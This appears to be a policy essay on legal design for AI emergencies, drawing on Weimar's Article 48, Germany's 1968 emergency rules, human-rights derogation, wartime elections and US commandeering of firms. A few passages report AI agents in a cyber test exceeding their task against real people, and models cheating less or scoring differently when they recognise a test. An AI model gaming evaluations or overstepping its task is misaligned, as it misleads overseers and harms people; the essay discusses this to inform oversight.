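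Executive discretion is the fastest option and the only one that covers any event. But if the trigger is whatever an official considers a threat, nobody can show that the official has used it wrongly. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to cut off access to two models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority for this plausible but the facts unclear. A test that people outside the government could apply would at least have shown which facts mattered.

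I would not expect any single trigger to suit every measure.

Under the decision rule, a cheap and reversible order needs much less certainty than a drastic one. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes interventions ranging from blocking one internet address or disconnecting one chip to cutting off a whole data center, and notes that broader ones can cause more collateral damage. If a narrow order cost $200 million, averted $40 billion of harm and carried almost no risk of entrenchment, it would be worth giving at a half-percent chance of a real threat, so the 8 percent alarm would easily justify it. A law could therefore let an official disconnect one model for a day or two, but require certification or measured harm for anything longer or broader.

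### Who holds the evidence

Whatever the trigger, the developer would hold most of the evidence for it. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials need to know before they order a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. The developer can often identify the source, but a cloud provider or network operator may control the measure needed to stop the incident.

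The developer also has reasons to play down the danger. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown hurts a company's operations and competitive position. A company might also exaggerate the danger of a rival's model. Officials who rely on one company's account can't easily correct for either bias.

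*AI Emergency Preparedness* proposes several ways around this. A government agency would regularly interview employees at AI companies, and inspectors would work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants. The government would also staff a hotline with people trained to recognize an AI emergency. In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, worried employees see the danger coming but do not know whom to call. A hotline is an inexpensive way to give them a contact, and it gives officials a source of information other than the company's management.

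Public testing bodies are another source of information. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that tests frontier models before their release. Its staff can tell ministers about a model's capabilities without relying on the developer's own results. But testing before release might not cover models that were never meant to be released, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the July intrusion.

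In August 2026, AISI reported an accident in one of its own cyber tests, in which AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and resumed most of its work around the start of October after tightening limits on internet access, introducing live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The pause was sensible, but it left the government with less independent evidence about cyberattacks for a while. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, also report that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

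### Models that suspect a test

Test results are weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Late-2026 findings suggest this can bias the results in either direction.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' behavior in safety tests with their behavior in similar situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, so an emergency trigger based on test scores could produce false alarms. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

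A small experiment on an Anthropic model points to the opposite danger. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a test that tempts models to cheat, saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one test environment, but it fits with the OpenAI result because the added line told the model what the test was about. If a model can work that out for itself, a good score may show only that it recognized the test.

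*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. Other governments may have little besides tests to judge a Chinese model by, since they cannot send inspectors into its developer's offices.

A test score alone is a poor reason to declare an emergency or to rule one out. Records of what a model did in real use are better evidence, if developers have kept them. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that American state laws make developers report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A legislature could close that gap now by requiring companies to preserve agents' activity logs for a fixed period and to hand them over when an official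 invokes the emergency trigger. This would cost far less than a mistaken shutdown and would require no emergency powers.

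## Who may declare an emergency: Weimar's Article 48 and Germany's postwar rules

Even with complete activity logs, someone has to decide whether the evidence amounts to an emergency. The constitution of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that lasted from 1919 until Hitler took power in 1933, let the president both declare an emergency and use the powers that came with it. In 1968, West Germany gave parliament the power to declare an emergency.

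### Article 48, clause by clause

The Weimar president's emergency powers came from Article 48 of the constitution, which Constitute Project (1919), a database of constitutions, prints in English. The article had five paragraphs:

1. If a German state failed in its duties under national law, the president could use the army to compel it.
2. If something seriously disturbed or threatened "public safety and peace", the president could take the measures needed to restore them, with the army if necessary. He could also temporarily suspend seven rights: personal liberty, the privacy of the home, the secrecy of mail and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association and property.
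3. The president had to inform the Reichstag, the elected lower house, of any such measure immediately, and revoke it if the Reichstag demanded.
4. When delay was dangerous, a state government could take similar temporary measures on its own territory, which the president or the Reichstag could cancel.
5. A later statute would settle the details.

The Reichstag never passed that statute, so no law defined what counted as a necessary measure. By 1930 most lawyers accepted that the president could issue decrees with the force of law. In *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Notverordnung*, the law professor Hensel (1930) wrote that such a decree could contain anything an ordinary statute could.

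As checks on the president, the constitution required the chancellor or a minister to countersign every decree and allowed a simple majority of the Reichstag to revoke it. But the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor, so the countersignature was a weak safeguard. According to *Die Staatsnotstandsplanung unter Papen und Schleicher*, a study of emergency planning in the republic's last year, chancellors from April 1930 on depended entirely on the president's confidence. That left revocation by the Reichstag as the main check. But Article 25 allowed the president to dissolve the Reichstag, though "only once upon the same ground", with a new election required within 60 days.

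### July 1930

Heinrich Brüning became chancellor in March 1930, early in the Great Depression, at the head of a minority government. According to *July 1930*, part of Weimarer Republik's online chronology, the Reichstag voted 256 to 193 on July 16 to reject his bill to close a budget deficit. President Paul von Hindenburg then put a modified version into force under Article 48. Two days later the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree, as the article's third paragraph allowed.

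Brüning was ready for this. Time's *Hindenburg into Dictator*, a news report from that month, describes him opening a red dispatch case and reading out an order dissolving the Reichstag while deputies shouted him down. The annulled measures lapsed, as the constitution required. On July 26 Hindenburg issued a new decree with substantially the same measures, and this time there was no Reichstag to revoke it.

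Hensel examined the July 26 decree five weeks later and rejected most of the popular objections. He thought that an economic crisis could threaten public order and that a decree could raise taxes, but the connection between the decree and the dissolution of the Reichstag troubled him. The government was citing an emergency that consisted partly of having no parliament, and it had created that part itself. Hensel doubted that Article 48's drafters had imagined a president using it to overcome an unwilling Reichstag, since they would have written the third paragraph differently if they had. German History in Documents and Images' *Passersby Read Election Posters for Various Parties Campaigning for the Reichstag Election* goes further and calls it "an unconstitutional act" to decree a bill that the Reichstag had rejected. Courts offered little help, because most lawyers believed that judges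 had to accept the president's political judgment about whether an emergency existed.

After July 1930, the threat of dissolution was often enough to keep the Reichstag from repealing emergency decrees. The September election raised the Nazis from 12 seats to 107, and the Social Democrats, still the largest party, had good reason to fear another one. In December they voted against repealing Chancellor Brüning's latest decrees because repeal could have led to a new dissolution, as Weimarer Republik's *December 1930* explains. The repeal motions failed by 292 votes to 254, according to the index of the Reichstagsprotokolle, the Reichstag's official record. In September 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen answered a Communist repeal motion by laying a dissolution order on the desk of the Reichstag's presiding officer. The order's stated reason was the danger that the Reichstag would demand the repeal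 of a decree.

### From Ebert to the Reichstag fire

Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president, had used Article 48 heavily without destroying parliamentary government. Hensel's article mentions decrees on foreign currency in 1923 and on fees for leaving the country in 1924, so Time was too generous when it reported that all 138 uses it counted had responded to a clear emergency such as a riot or an attempted coup. Still, Ebert faced armed uprisings and hyperinflation, and he did not dissolve the Reichstag to reissue a decree it had just annulled.

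His example may also have done slower damage. In *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, a collection of documents on the Enabling Act, Morsey (2010) counts 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923. In the same years the Reichstag passed six enabling acts, laws that temporarily gave its legislative power to the cabinet. Morsey argues that the decrees and acts accustomed Germans to seeing the Reichstag bypassed or giving up its power voluntarily.

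Under Brüning and his successors, decrees replaced most ordinary legislation within two years. Morsey reprints the annual totals:

| Year | Emergency decrees | Statutes passed by the Reichstag |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 5 | 98 |
| 1931 | 42 | 34 |
| 1932 | 60 | 5 |

The numbers are only a rough measure of the change, because a single decree could cover a great deal. The decree of July 26, 1930, for example, contained an entire national budget.

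On July 20, 1932, Papen used Article 48 against the government of Prussia, which had about three-fifths of Germany's population and its largest police force. Social Democrats led the state's caretaker government. Three days earlier, a street battle in Altona, near Hamburg, had left 18 people dead. Hindenburg issued a decree making Papen commissioner for Prussia, and Papen removed its ministers. In October the republic's constitutional court found that Prussia had not violated its duties, but left most of the commissioner's powers in place. When Hitler became chancellor three months later, his government inherited control of Prussia, and Hermann Göring took charge of its police.

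Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag again on February 1, 1933. On February 27 an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended all seven of the rights listed in Article 48. As in July 1930, no Reichstag was sitting that could revoke the decree. The police used it to arrest Communists and other opponents in the last days of an election campaign. It stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945, and Morsey calls it the real constitution of the Third Reich.

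### The Enabling Act and its expiry date

Article 48 and the Enabling Act of March 1933 worked differently, though people often confuse them. The Fire Decree rested on the president's powers under Article 48, and a new Reichstag could in theory have revoked it. With the Enabling Act, the Reichstag amended the constitution and let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag's approval. According to the text of *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* in German History in Documents and Images, those laws could depart from the constitution as long as they did not affect the Reichstag and the upper house as institutions. The act would expire on April 1, 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced Hitler's. Hitler assured the deputies that he would use it only in emergencies.

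The amendment needed a two-thirds majority. The government shut out all 81 Communist deputies. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were under arrest or had fled, and the 94 who attended all voted no. Hitler got his majority with the help of the Catholic Center Party, to which he had made a series of promises. Joseph Ersing, a Center deputy, testified in 1947 that his colleagues had relied on those promises and had expected terrible violence if they refused. A two-thirds rule is normally strong protection, but it is much weaker when the government can arrest legislators.

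Morsey's documents also show that in January 1937, with the act due to expire, officials drafted a permanent replacement, but Hitler preferred an extension, partly because of how it would look abroad. The law required the Reichstag to approve a renewal, but its members were by then all Nazis, and nobody who could have refused was left. It unanimously extended the act to 1941 and then, in 1939, to May 10, 1943. As that date approached, one official listed the option of letting the act lapse, since only a few lawyers still remembered that the government's legislative power depended on it. Hitler instead ordered the cabinet to keep using the power and reserved the right to have the Reichstag confirm this later.

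### Did Article 48 destroy the republic?

Historians have argued about Weimar's rule by decree since the 1950s, when Werner Conze and Karl Dietrich Bracher took opposing positions. Conze held that the parties had already lost the ability to govern by 1930 and that rule by decree filled the gap. Bracher saw the cabinets that governed by decree as the first stage of the republic's collapse.

The election results support Conze, at least for the later years. According to Weimarer Republik's *September 1930*, the gains of the extreme parties made a working majority practically impossible. After the July 1932 election, the Nazis and Communists together held 319 of 608 seats, so no coalition of democratic parties could have outvoted them. Reinhold Maier, a liberal who voted for the Enabling Act, insisted in 1947 that events would have been the same without it. He had an interest in believing this,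 but by March 1933 he may well have been right.

The timing supports Bracher. German History in Documents and Images' *The Brüning Cabinet (March 30, 1930)* notes that Brüning announced from the start that he would govern by decree if the Reichstag did not support him. It also suggests that opponents of parliamentary government had been working toward such a cabinet for some time. Brüning may still have been able to win a majority in July 1930. Time quotes the Social Democratic leader Rudolf Breitscheid telling him that "we have practically been running after you". Breitscheid may have exaggerated, but the Nazis then had only 12 seats, and the next regular election was almost two years away.

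On balance, Article 48 weakened parliamentary government as well as substituting for it. A chancellor who could decree his budget had less reason to bargain for votes, and parties could leave unpopular taxes to him. Once there was no majority in parliament, the same power kept the government running. By 1933 it was available to a chancellor who wanted to end the republic. Article 48 did not cause mass unemployment or make millions of people vote for Hitler, and better drafting alone would probably not have saved Weimar. Better drafting would, however, have blocked the move Brüning made in July 1930.

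### The 1968 repairs

West Germany's founders changed both the parliamentary system and the emergency rules. Under the 1949 constitution (*Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany*, English edition, 2012), the president is mostly a figurehead. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, so parties that agree only on removing a chancellor cannot leave the country without a government. The founders included no general power to rule by decree. They also left out detailed rules for war, and the Western Allies kept their own emergency rights in West Germany until its parliament added those rules.

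West Germany added emergency rules to its constitution in 1968. The most far-reaching emergency under these rules is the "state of defense", which requires an armed attack on German territory or the imminent threat of one. The government must request it, but the Bundestag decides, by two-thirds of the votes cast and at least a majority of all its members. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, must also consent. The chancellor then takes command of the armed forces. The Weimar president could declare an emergency and then direct it, whereas a chancellor first needs opposition votes, unless the governing parties already hold two-thirds of the seats.

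The constitution provides for a Joint Committee to act if parliament cannot meet in a war. The Bundestag supplies two-thirds of its current 48 members, in proportion to party strength, and may not choose federal ministers for these seats. Each of the 16 states sends one member of the Bundesrat. The committee can declare the state of defense by a two-thirds vote and pass laws, but it cannot amend or suspend the constitution. The Weimar constitution also provided for a standing committee to protect the Reichstag's rights when it was not sitting, but gave it only investigative powers. If an armed attack has begun and no federal authority can declare the state of defense, it takes effect automatically from the start of the attack.

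Several other rules would have stopped Brüning. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defense, and if its term would run out, it continues until six months after the emergency ends. The Bundestag and Bundesrat can cancel the government's emergency measures, repeal the Joint Committee's laws and end the state of defense at any time, all by ordinary majorities. It therefore takes more votes to begin the emergency than to end it. The Federal Constitutional Court keeps working, and the Joint Committee may change the law governing the court only if the court agrees that it needs the change to keep functioning.

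The 1968 amendments also gave all Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. This comes close to writing Locke's "appeal to heaven" into law. It is unclear how the right would work in practice, since people would have to decide for themselves that other remedies had failed, and they could count on a court to agree only if the resistance succeeded. The right may matter more as a message to soldiers and civil servants that their duty to obey has limits.

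### Protest in 1968 and little use since

Many Germans saw the amendments as a return to Article 48. Students, trade unions and prominent academics campaigned against them for years, and tens of thousands of people marched on Bonn, the capital, on May 11, 1968. They feared that a government would use emergency powers against strikes and dissent. Their fear had some basis, because the first draft, presented in 1960 by Interior Minister Gerhard Schröder (no relation to the later chancellor), gave the executive much more power. Schröder had also described an emergency as "the hour of the executive".

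The Bundestag passed the amendments on May 30 by 384 votes to 100, despite the protests. But West Germany had argued over these rules for most of a decade instead of rushing them through in a crisis, and the long argument improved them. The final text moved power from the government to parliament and barred the authorities from using the main emergency powers against lawful industrial disputes.

For more than fifty years after 1968, Germany never declared a state of defense. It has regularly used the provisions that let soldiers help after natural disasters, mostly in floods. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government relied on the law on infectious diseases rather than the 1968 powers. The Bundestag itself declared the national epidemic emergency that gave the health minister extra powers, and it lowered its quorum to a quarter of its members so that it could keep meeting. The long disuse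 of the state of defense shows that German governments have not used emergency powers for convenience, as Brüning and Papen used Article 48, but it can't show whether the Joint Committee would work in a war or whether a determined government would obey it.

### Who should declare an AI emergency

The state of defense would be a poor fit for most AI emergencies. The theft of a model's weights is not an attack by armed force, and an AI system's escape from its operator's control probably isn't one either. The automatic declaration would also not work, since it depends on an attack that everyone can see.

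The division of labor is more useful. One official could still order a brief, narrow shutdown alone, but a longer or broader one would need a declaration from a committee that the legislature had chosen in advance, with members from every large party and none from the agency giving the orders. A committee of a few dozen people could vote within hours, provided its members had a secure way to meet if an attack took down ordinary communications.

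A two-thirds requirement lowers the chance that officials will keep their powers, but it also lets a minority block action against a real threat, which raises the chance that officials will act too late. That risk is worth accepting for measures such as taking control of companies or shutting down whole networks. A simple majority would be enough for a short extension of a narrow order, and it should always be able to end the emergency.

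The committee also needs information from sources other than the developer and the minister who wants the powers. Otherwise the separation will be mostly formal. In Germany the government must brief the Joint Committee on its plans for a state of defense before one occurs. An AI committee would need similar briefings, a small technical staff, and the right to question public testers such as the UK AI Security Institute without going through a minister.

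Finally, the official who uses the powers must not be able to remove or overrule the body that can end them. In Weimar the president removed that body by dissolving the Reichstag. An American president cannot dissolve Congress but can veto its resolution to end a national emergency, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. A legislature writing an AI emergency law could avoid this problem by making the powers lapse unless it votes to continue them. It should also leave out any new power to detain people without a hearing, because detention would do little to contain an AI system and the German government used it in March 1933 to keep opponents away from the vote.

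## What must continue during an emergency: elections, legislatures and basic rights

The Reichstag Fire Decree set no date for restoring the rights it suspended. After the Second World War, governments wrote treaties that let a state suspend only some rights in an emergency, and only under certain conditions. Lawyers call this formal, temporary suspension a derogation. The two main treaties are the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a United Nations treaty that most countries have joined, including the United States but not China.

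### The conditions for suspending rights

Article 4 of the Covenant and Article 15 of the Convention set nearly the same test. A state may derogate only in a public emergency that threatens "the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must meet its other obligations under international law and notify the other member states of what it has suspended and why. The Covenant also requires an official proclamation and forbids measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

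The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984) require that an emergency affect the whole population and endanger people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. Economic trouble alone does not qualify, and neither does "an apprehension of potential danger". The European Court of Human Rights is somewhat more lenient. According to its *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), a crisis in one region can be enough, as in Northern Ireland, and a state need not wait for disaster to strike. The court usually defers to governments on whether an emergency exists, but it ruled against Armenia, which had declared one over post-election protests in its capital.

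A long AI-driven attack on a country's hospitals and power stations would probably meet either version of the test, and the July 2026 OpenAI incident would meet neither. The theft of a model's weights is a harder case because the thief might not use the model for months. Ministers would need evidence that serious harm was imminent under the Siracusa Principles, though the European court might accept less.

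Even in an emergency, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights forbid states to suspend the right to life or the bans on torture, slavery and punishment under a law passed after the act. The Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. The Covenant also protects freedom of thought and religion and recognition as a person before the law, and it bans imprisonment for failing to fulfill a contract. The United Nations' *General Comment No. 29* (2001), an official interpretation of Article 4 of the Covenant, also protects the core of a fair trial. Only a court may convict someone of a crime, and detainees must always be able to ask a court to rule on their detention.

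Neither treaty includes the right to vote among the rights that states cannot suspend, so the main protections for elections are national constitutions and the requirement that emergency measures be strictly necessary.

The United States has joined the Covenant, but its courts do not enforce it directly, and the US Constitution has no general derogation clause. The Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, only in cases of rebellion or invasion. An AI system that has escaped its operator's control is not obviously either.

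### What stopping a dangerous model would require

Most measures against a dangerous model would not require derogation, because the treaties already let governments limit many rights for reasons such as public safety. *General Comment No. 29* considers ordinary limits on movement and assembly generally sufficient even in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident. The Siracusa Principles forbid derogation when ordinary limits would be adequate.

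Switching off a model or disconnecting a data center mainly affects the owner's property. The Covenant contains no right to property, and a protocol to the European Convention lets states control the use of property in the general interest. Investigators can search a developer's offices and copy its activity logs under an ordinary warrant. A narrow ban on publishing stolen weights limits free expression, but both treaties permit such limits for national security. Governments could also order a company's engineers to help, since neither treaty counts work demanded in a life-threatening emergency as forced labor.

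A nationwide internet shutdown would stop journalists from reporting and opponents from organizing, and a government would struggle to show that no narrower measure could work. A deliberate power blackout, which some planners consider a last resort, could kill hospital patients. No government can suspend the right to life, so officials planning a blackout also have to plan how to keep hospitals running. Holding people for long periods without charge would probably require a derogation in Europe.

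Greene (2020), a legal scholar writing as Europe went into lockdown, disagreed with this preference for ordinary limits. He argued that states should derogate openly, because fitting extraordinary measures into ordinary law risks making them normal. His argument is strong when a government confines a whole population to its homes, but much weaker when it switches off a single model. Declaring that the life of the nation is at risk could also encourage officials to ask for more powers, and a derogation can last for many years, as the European court's guide acknowledges.

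### Parliaments in the pandemic

Someone must be able to question and cancel the measures a government chooses in an emergency. In *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law*, written for the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues (2020) hold that parliament must keep meeting throughout an emergency and that nobody should be able to dissolve it. Germany already bars dissolution during a state of defense. They also hold that the government should put its emergency decrees before parliament quickly, and that members should be able to reject one provision without rejecting the whole decree.

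The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether parliaments could do this when it was dangerous for their members to share a room. They found several ways:

- **Reduced attendance.** Sweden's parties agreed that 55 of the 349 members would attend votes, in proportion to party strength. France also limited the number of members in the chamber and dealt only with urgent bills and questions to ministers.
- **Remote sittings.** In April 2020 Britain's House of Commons let up to 120 members take part by video, with about 50 in the chamber. It added remote voting in May but dropped it within weeks.
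- **Proxy votes.** The US House of Representatives let one member cast votes for up to ten absent colleagues. In Britain, a single party official ended up holding proxies for hundreds of members.
- **Small committees.** While New Zealand's parliament was adjourned, an 11-member committee questioned ministers and experts in public. The leader of the opposition chaired it, and opposition members had a majority.

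These arrangements allowed votes to continue but did less to preserve scrutiny of the government. England's first lockdown rules took effect on March 26, 2020, the day after Parliament went into recess, and the Commons did not debate them until May 4, by which time the government had already amended them. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2021 that parliamentary oversight of such decisions had been extremely limited. The main reason was that the law let ministers make the rules first and seek approval later, which better video links would not have changed. PACE (2020), the Council of Europe's assembly of national legislators, insisted that parliaments must continue to represent people, make laws and oversee the government during a health crisis.

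New Zealand's committee is the most useful model for an AI emergency. It could not pass laws, but it made ministers explain their decisions every few days to people looking for mistakes. Technical fixes such as remote sittings are less reliable, because an AI-driven attack might take down communications, and someone could cast a vote using a convincing fake of a member's face and voice. Legislatures would need a backup meeting place, a way to confirm identities in person, and a procedure that works on paper.

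### American state legislatures

In the United States, emergency planning has focused on the president and the governors, although state legislatures control much of the law on policing, utilities and elections. Many of these legislatures meet for only part of the year. The Texas legislature ordinarily meets for 140 days every two years, and only the governor can call it back early. During the pandemic, the governor therefore decided whether legislators could meet to check the governor's own powers, and they did not meet until January 2021.

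Thirty-five state constitutions contain a "continuity of government" provision, based on a template the federal government promoted during the Cold War. These provisions typically let the legislature fill vacant offices and take other measures to keep the government running after an "enemy attack". Legislatures have rarely used them, and courts have hardly interpreted them. A foreign state's cyberattack might count as an enemy attack, but a criminal's might not, and a model that escaped from an American laboratory would involve no obvious enemy. States could amend the provisions now to cover any event that stops the government from working and to let legislators call themselves into session. The pandemic has made this politically easier, because many legislatures have since taken emergency authority back from governors.

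### Wartime elections in three countries

Postponing an election is the most drastic of the four kinds of emergency action, and democracies at war have disagreed about whether to do it.

| Case | Who decided | Delay | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1864 and 1944 | Existing law set the date | None | None needed |
| Britain, 1940 to 1945 | Parliament, in five separate acts | More than four and a half years | The main parties, governing in coalition |
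| Ukraine, since 2022 | A law passed before the full-scale invasion; parliament renews martial law | More than two and a half years for the president | A 2023 agreement among the parties, and strong public support |

In August 1864, during the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln privately expected to lose the coming election. He went ahead with it and won, after most Union states had changed their laws to let soldiers vote in the field. He said afterwards that "we can not have free government without elections". In 1944 Congress argued bitterly over how soldiers abroad should vote, but more than 2.5 million of them voted. Both elections were easier to hold because most voters lived far from the fighting, which may not be true in other countries at war. The 1864 result effectively excluded the Confederate states.

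Britain's Parliament, elected in 1935, was due to expire in November 1940, when German bombers were attacking British cities. It extended its own life a year at a time until 1945. The House of Lords could have blocked each extension, because the Parliament Act of 1911 lets the Commons override the Lords on most bills but not on one that prolongs Parliament. The Commons also kept its power over the government. In May 1940 a revolt over the failed Norwegian campaign brought down Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain without an election. Voters removed his successor, Winston Churchill, in July 1945, before the war with Japan had ended.

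Ukraine has postponed its elections under a general rule, not through separate decisions. Ukrainian law prohibits elections under martial law (New Eastern Europe, 2026). The president's five-year term would otherwise have ended in May 2024. *Elections under Martial Law* notes that the country's constitutional court has not ruled on presidential elections in wartime. It also describes a late-2023 agreement among the parliamentary parties to hold no elections until six months after martial law ends. President Volodymyr Zelensky's popularity had soared after the invasion, so he might well have gained from an early vote.

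Ukraine's parliament still has to renew martial law, and it did so for the 21st time on October 26, 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Верховная рада в 21-й раз продлила военное положение в Украине* (2026). Центр журналистских расследований's *Рада продлила военное положение и мобилизацию еще на 90 дней* (2026) reported 293 votes in favor, with 226 needed for a majority.

That consent is under strain, as Washington has pressed for a vote and Moscow calls Ukraine's leaders illegitimate. *Zelenskyy Faces Pressure to Hold Elections. What Stands in the Way?* (Schneid, 2026) reported in August that a former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had called for a wartime election. Two days later his associates were urging preparations for a postwar one, according to *Fedorov pivots to urging preparation for postwar elections, not an immediate vote* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). The practical case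 for waiting remains strong. *About nine million abroad, millions under occupation, soldiers at the front* (Zoria, 2026) lists the groups that Zelensky says could not vote.

PACE's *Elections in times of crisis* (2026) states that elections cannot be held under martial law. That goes too far as a general rule, since it would let a government avoid voters by prolonging martial law. Alivizatos and colleagues are more careful, finding no general principle against voting in an emergency, though they think armed conflict normally rules out a democratic election. They also warn that a government facing defeat may declare or prolong an emergency to avoid a vote. Their safeguards for postponing an election include court review, talks with all parties, a limit on the delay and a qualified majority in parliament, and PACE recommends much the same.

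Kyrgyzstan shows why such safeguards matter. In October 2020 its parliament postponed elections while the country prepared a new constitution, partly citing a need to "stabilize" the situation there. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Amicus Curiae Brief Relating to the Postponement of Elections* observed that this suggested an undeclared emergency. It repeated the Commission's advice that a parliament sitting past its term has limited legitimacy and should not change the constitution.

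### Delaying an election after an AI attack

Suppose that on the eve of an election, an AI-driven attack takes down mobile networks and the computers that check voters' names. People can still mark paper ballots, and poll workers can check names against printed lists if they have them. Officials could also extend voting by a day or let the worst-hit districts vote later. PACE urges governments to prepare with independent audits, stress tests and rehearsals. Internet voting would be a poor choice here because it would expose the ballots to the attacker, although Alivizatos and colleagues consider it a possible fallback in a pandemic and Zelensky has suggested it for soldiers.

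A short election delay makes sense if a few more days would allow people to reach a polling place or officials to determine who may vote. New York was holding a mayoral primary on September 11, 2001, when the attacks began. Officials stopped the voting and held the primary two weeks later, which gave voters a fair chance to vote. Mayor Rudy Giuliani then asked to stay in office for three extra months, which would have kept him in power after voters had chosen someone else. The state legislature did not agree, and his successor took over on schedule.

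AI-generated lies are a much weaker reason to delay an election. They would probably continue until the new date, and a government that could postpone a vote because the public had been misled could postpone any election it expected to lose. A court can instead annul a result based on evidence, as Romania's constitutional court did in 2024 after allegations of foreign interference on social media. *Conditions and legal standards* reports that the case led the Venice Commission to examine when courts may do this. Annulment is also drastic, but if the court is independent, the government does not control it.

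American law already limits the damage that delaying an election could do. Congress sets the date of federal elections, and the president cannot change it. Since 2022 federal law has let a state extend voting for president after an "extraordinary and catastrophic" event, but only under a state law passed before election day. The president's term ends on January 20 even if nobody has voted, so a president could not stay in office by delaying the election.

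Alivizatos and colleagues would let a government or election authority delay an election by up to two months. In an AI emergency, an independent election authority should make that decision. A two-week limit would be safer, and any longer delay should require a two-thirds vote of the legislature. The order should cover only places where people cannot vote. It should also set a new date rather than tie the election to the end of the emergency, as Ukraine does, because an AI emergency may have no clear end.

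## Taking control of private companies, from wartime railways to AI labs

Private companies hold the AI models, the activity logs and much of the expertise, so a government could lack what it needs to end an AI emergency even if its elections and legislature kept running. A government commandeers private firms when it forces them to supply goods, change their work or surrender control. The United States has done this often, mostly in wartime.

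### Five degrees of control

| Degree | American example | Legal basis | Payment | How control ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Navigation receivers for British troops in Iraq, 2003 | Defense Production Act | Contract price | With delivery |
| Compelled contract | General Motors ventilators, 2020 | Defense Production Act | $489 million | With delivery of 30,000 ventilators, about five months later |
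| Allocation of output | Steel, copper and aluminum, 1951 to 1953 | Defense Production Act | Buyers paid for the metal, mostly under price ceilings | Congress withdrew most of the power over civilian goods |
| Government operation | Railways, 1917 to 1920 | A 1916 army funding law | Average income of the three years to June 1917 | Congress returned the lines on March 1, 1920 |
| Public ownership | Nuclear material and the plants that made it, from 1946 | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Just compensation | Congress allowed private reactors in 1954 and private fuel in 1964 |

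Priority orders are routine. The Defense Department uses about 300,000 a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021). The supplier sells something it already makes, and another customer waits longer. A compelled contract requires a company to accept work it may not want. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) lists the 2020 ventilator orders to General Motors and General Electric among the uses of this power. But General Motors had teamed up with a ventilator maker before its order arrived, so the case is weak evidence that a government can force an unwilling company to make something new.

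Allocation applies to a whole market. During the Korean War, officials divided scarce metals between military and civilian production and decided how much each industry could have.

The railways are the largest American case of the government running private companies. By December 1917, eight months after the country entered the First World War, freight bound for Atlantic ports had jammed the eastern lines. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways and put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge, while the existing staff kept the trains running. In March 1918 Congress fixed the owners' compensation and required federal control to end within 21 months of a peace treaty. McAdoo later asked for five more years, and the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused both. Federal control, which cost the Treasury more than $1 billion, ended because Congress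 had set a time limit early on.

In the Second World War the government seized dozens of plants, usually over labor disputes. One unusual case was Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer whose chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey the War Labor Board's orders about his workers' union. In April 1944 two soldiers picked Avery up and carried him out of his Chicago office. The government gave the business back within two weeks, but the dispute continued, and in December the Army seized the company's stores and warehouses in several cities. The law covered plants that produced things for the war. A district judge ruled that Montgomery Ward, as a retailer, was not engaged in production, but an appeals court disagreed. The Army returned the property in October 1945, before the Supreme Court could settle the question.

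Owners could at least recover money. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $2,241.26 to a coal company for losses during federal control of its mine in 1943, although the company's own managers had kept running it day to day.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of nearly all fissionable material and the plants that produced it. The act also barred private patents on nuclear weapons and kept nuclear data secret no matter who had discovered it. There was little private property to take, since the government had paid for the wartime bomb program and already owned its main plants. Companies such as General Electric went on running those plants under contract. Public ownership of AI would be much harder and far more expensive, because private investors paid for the leading models.

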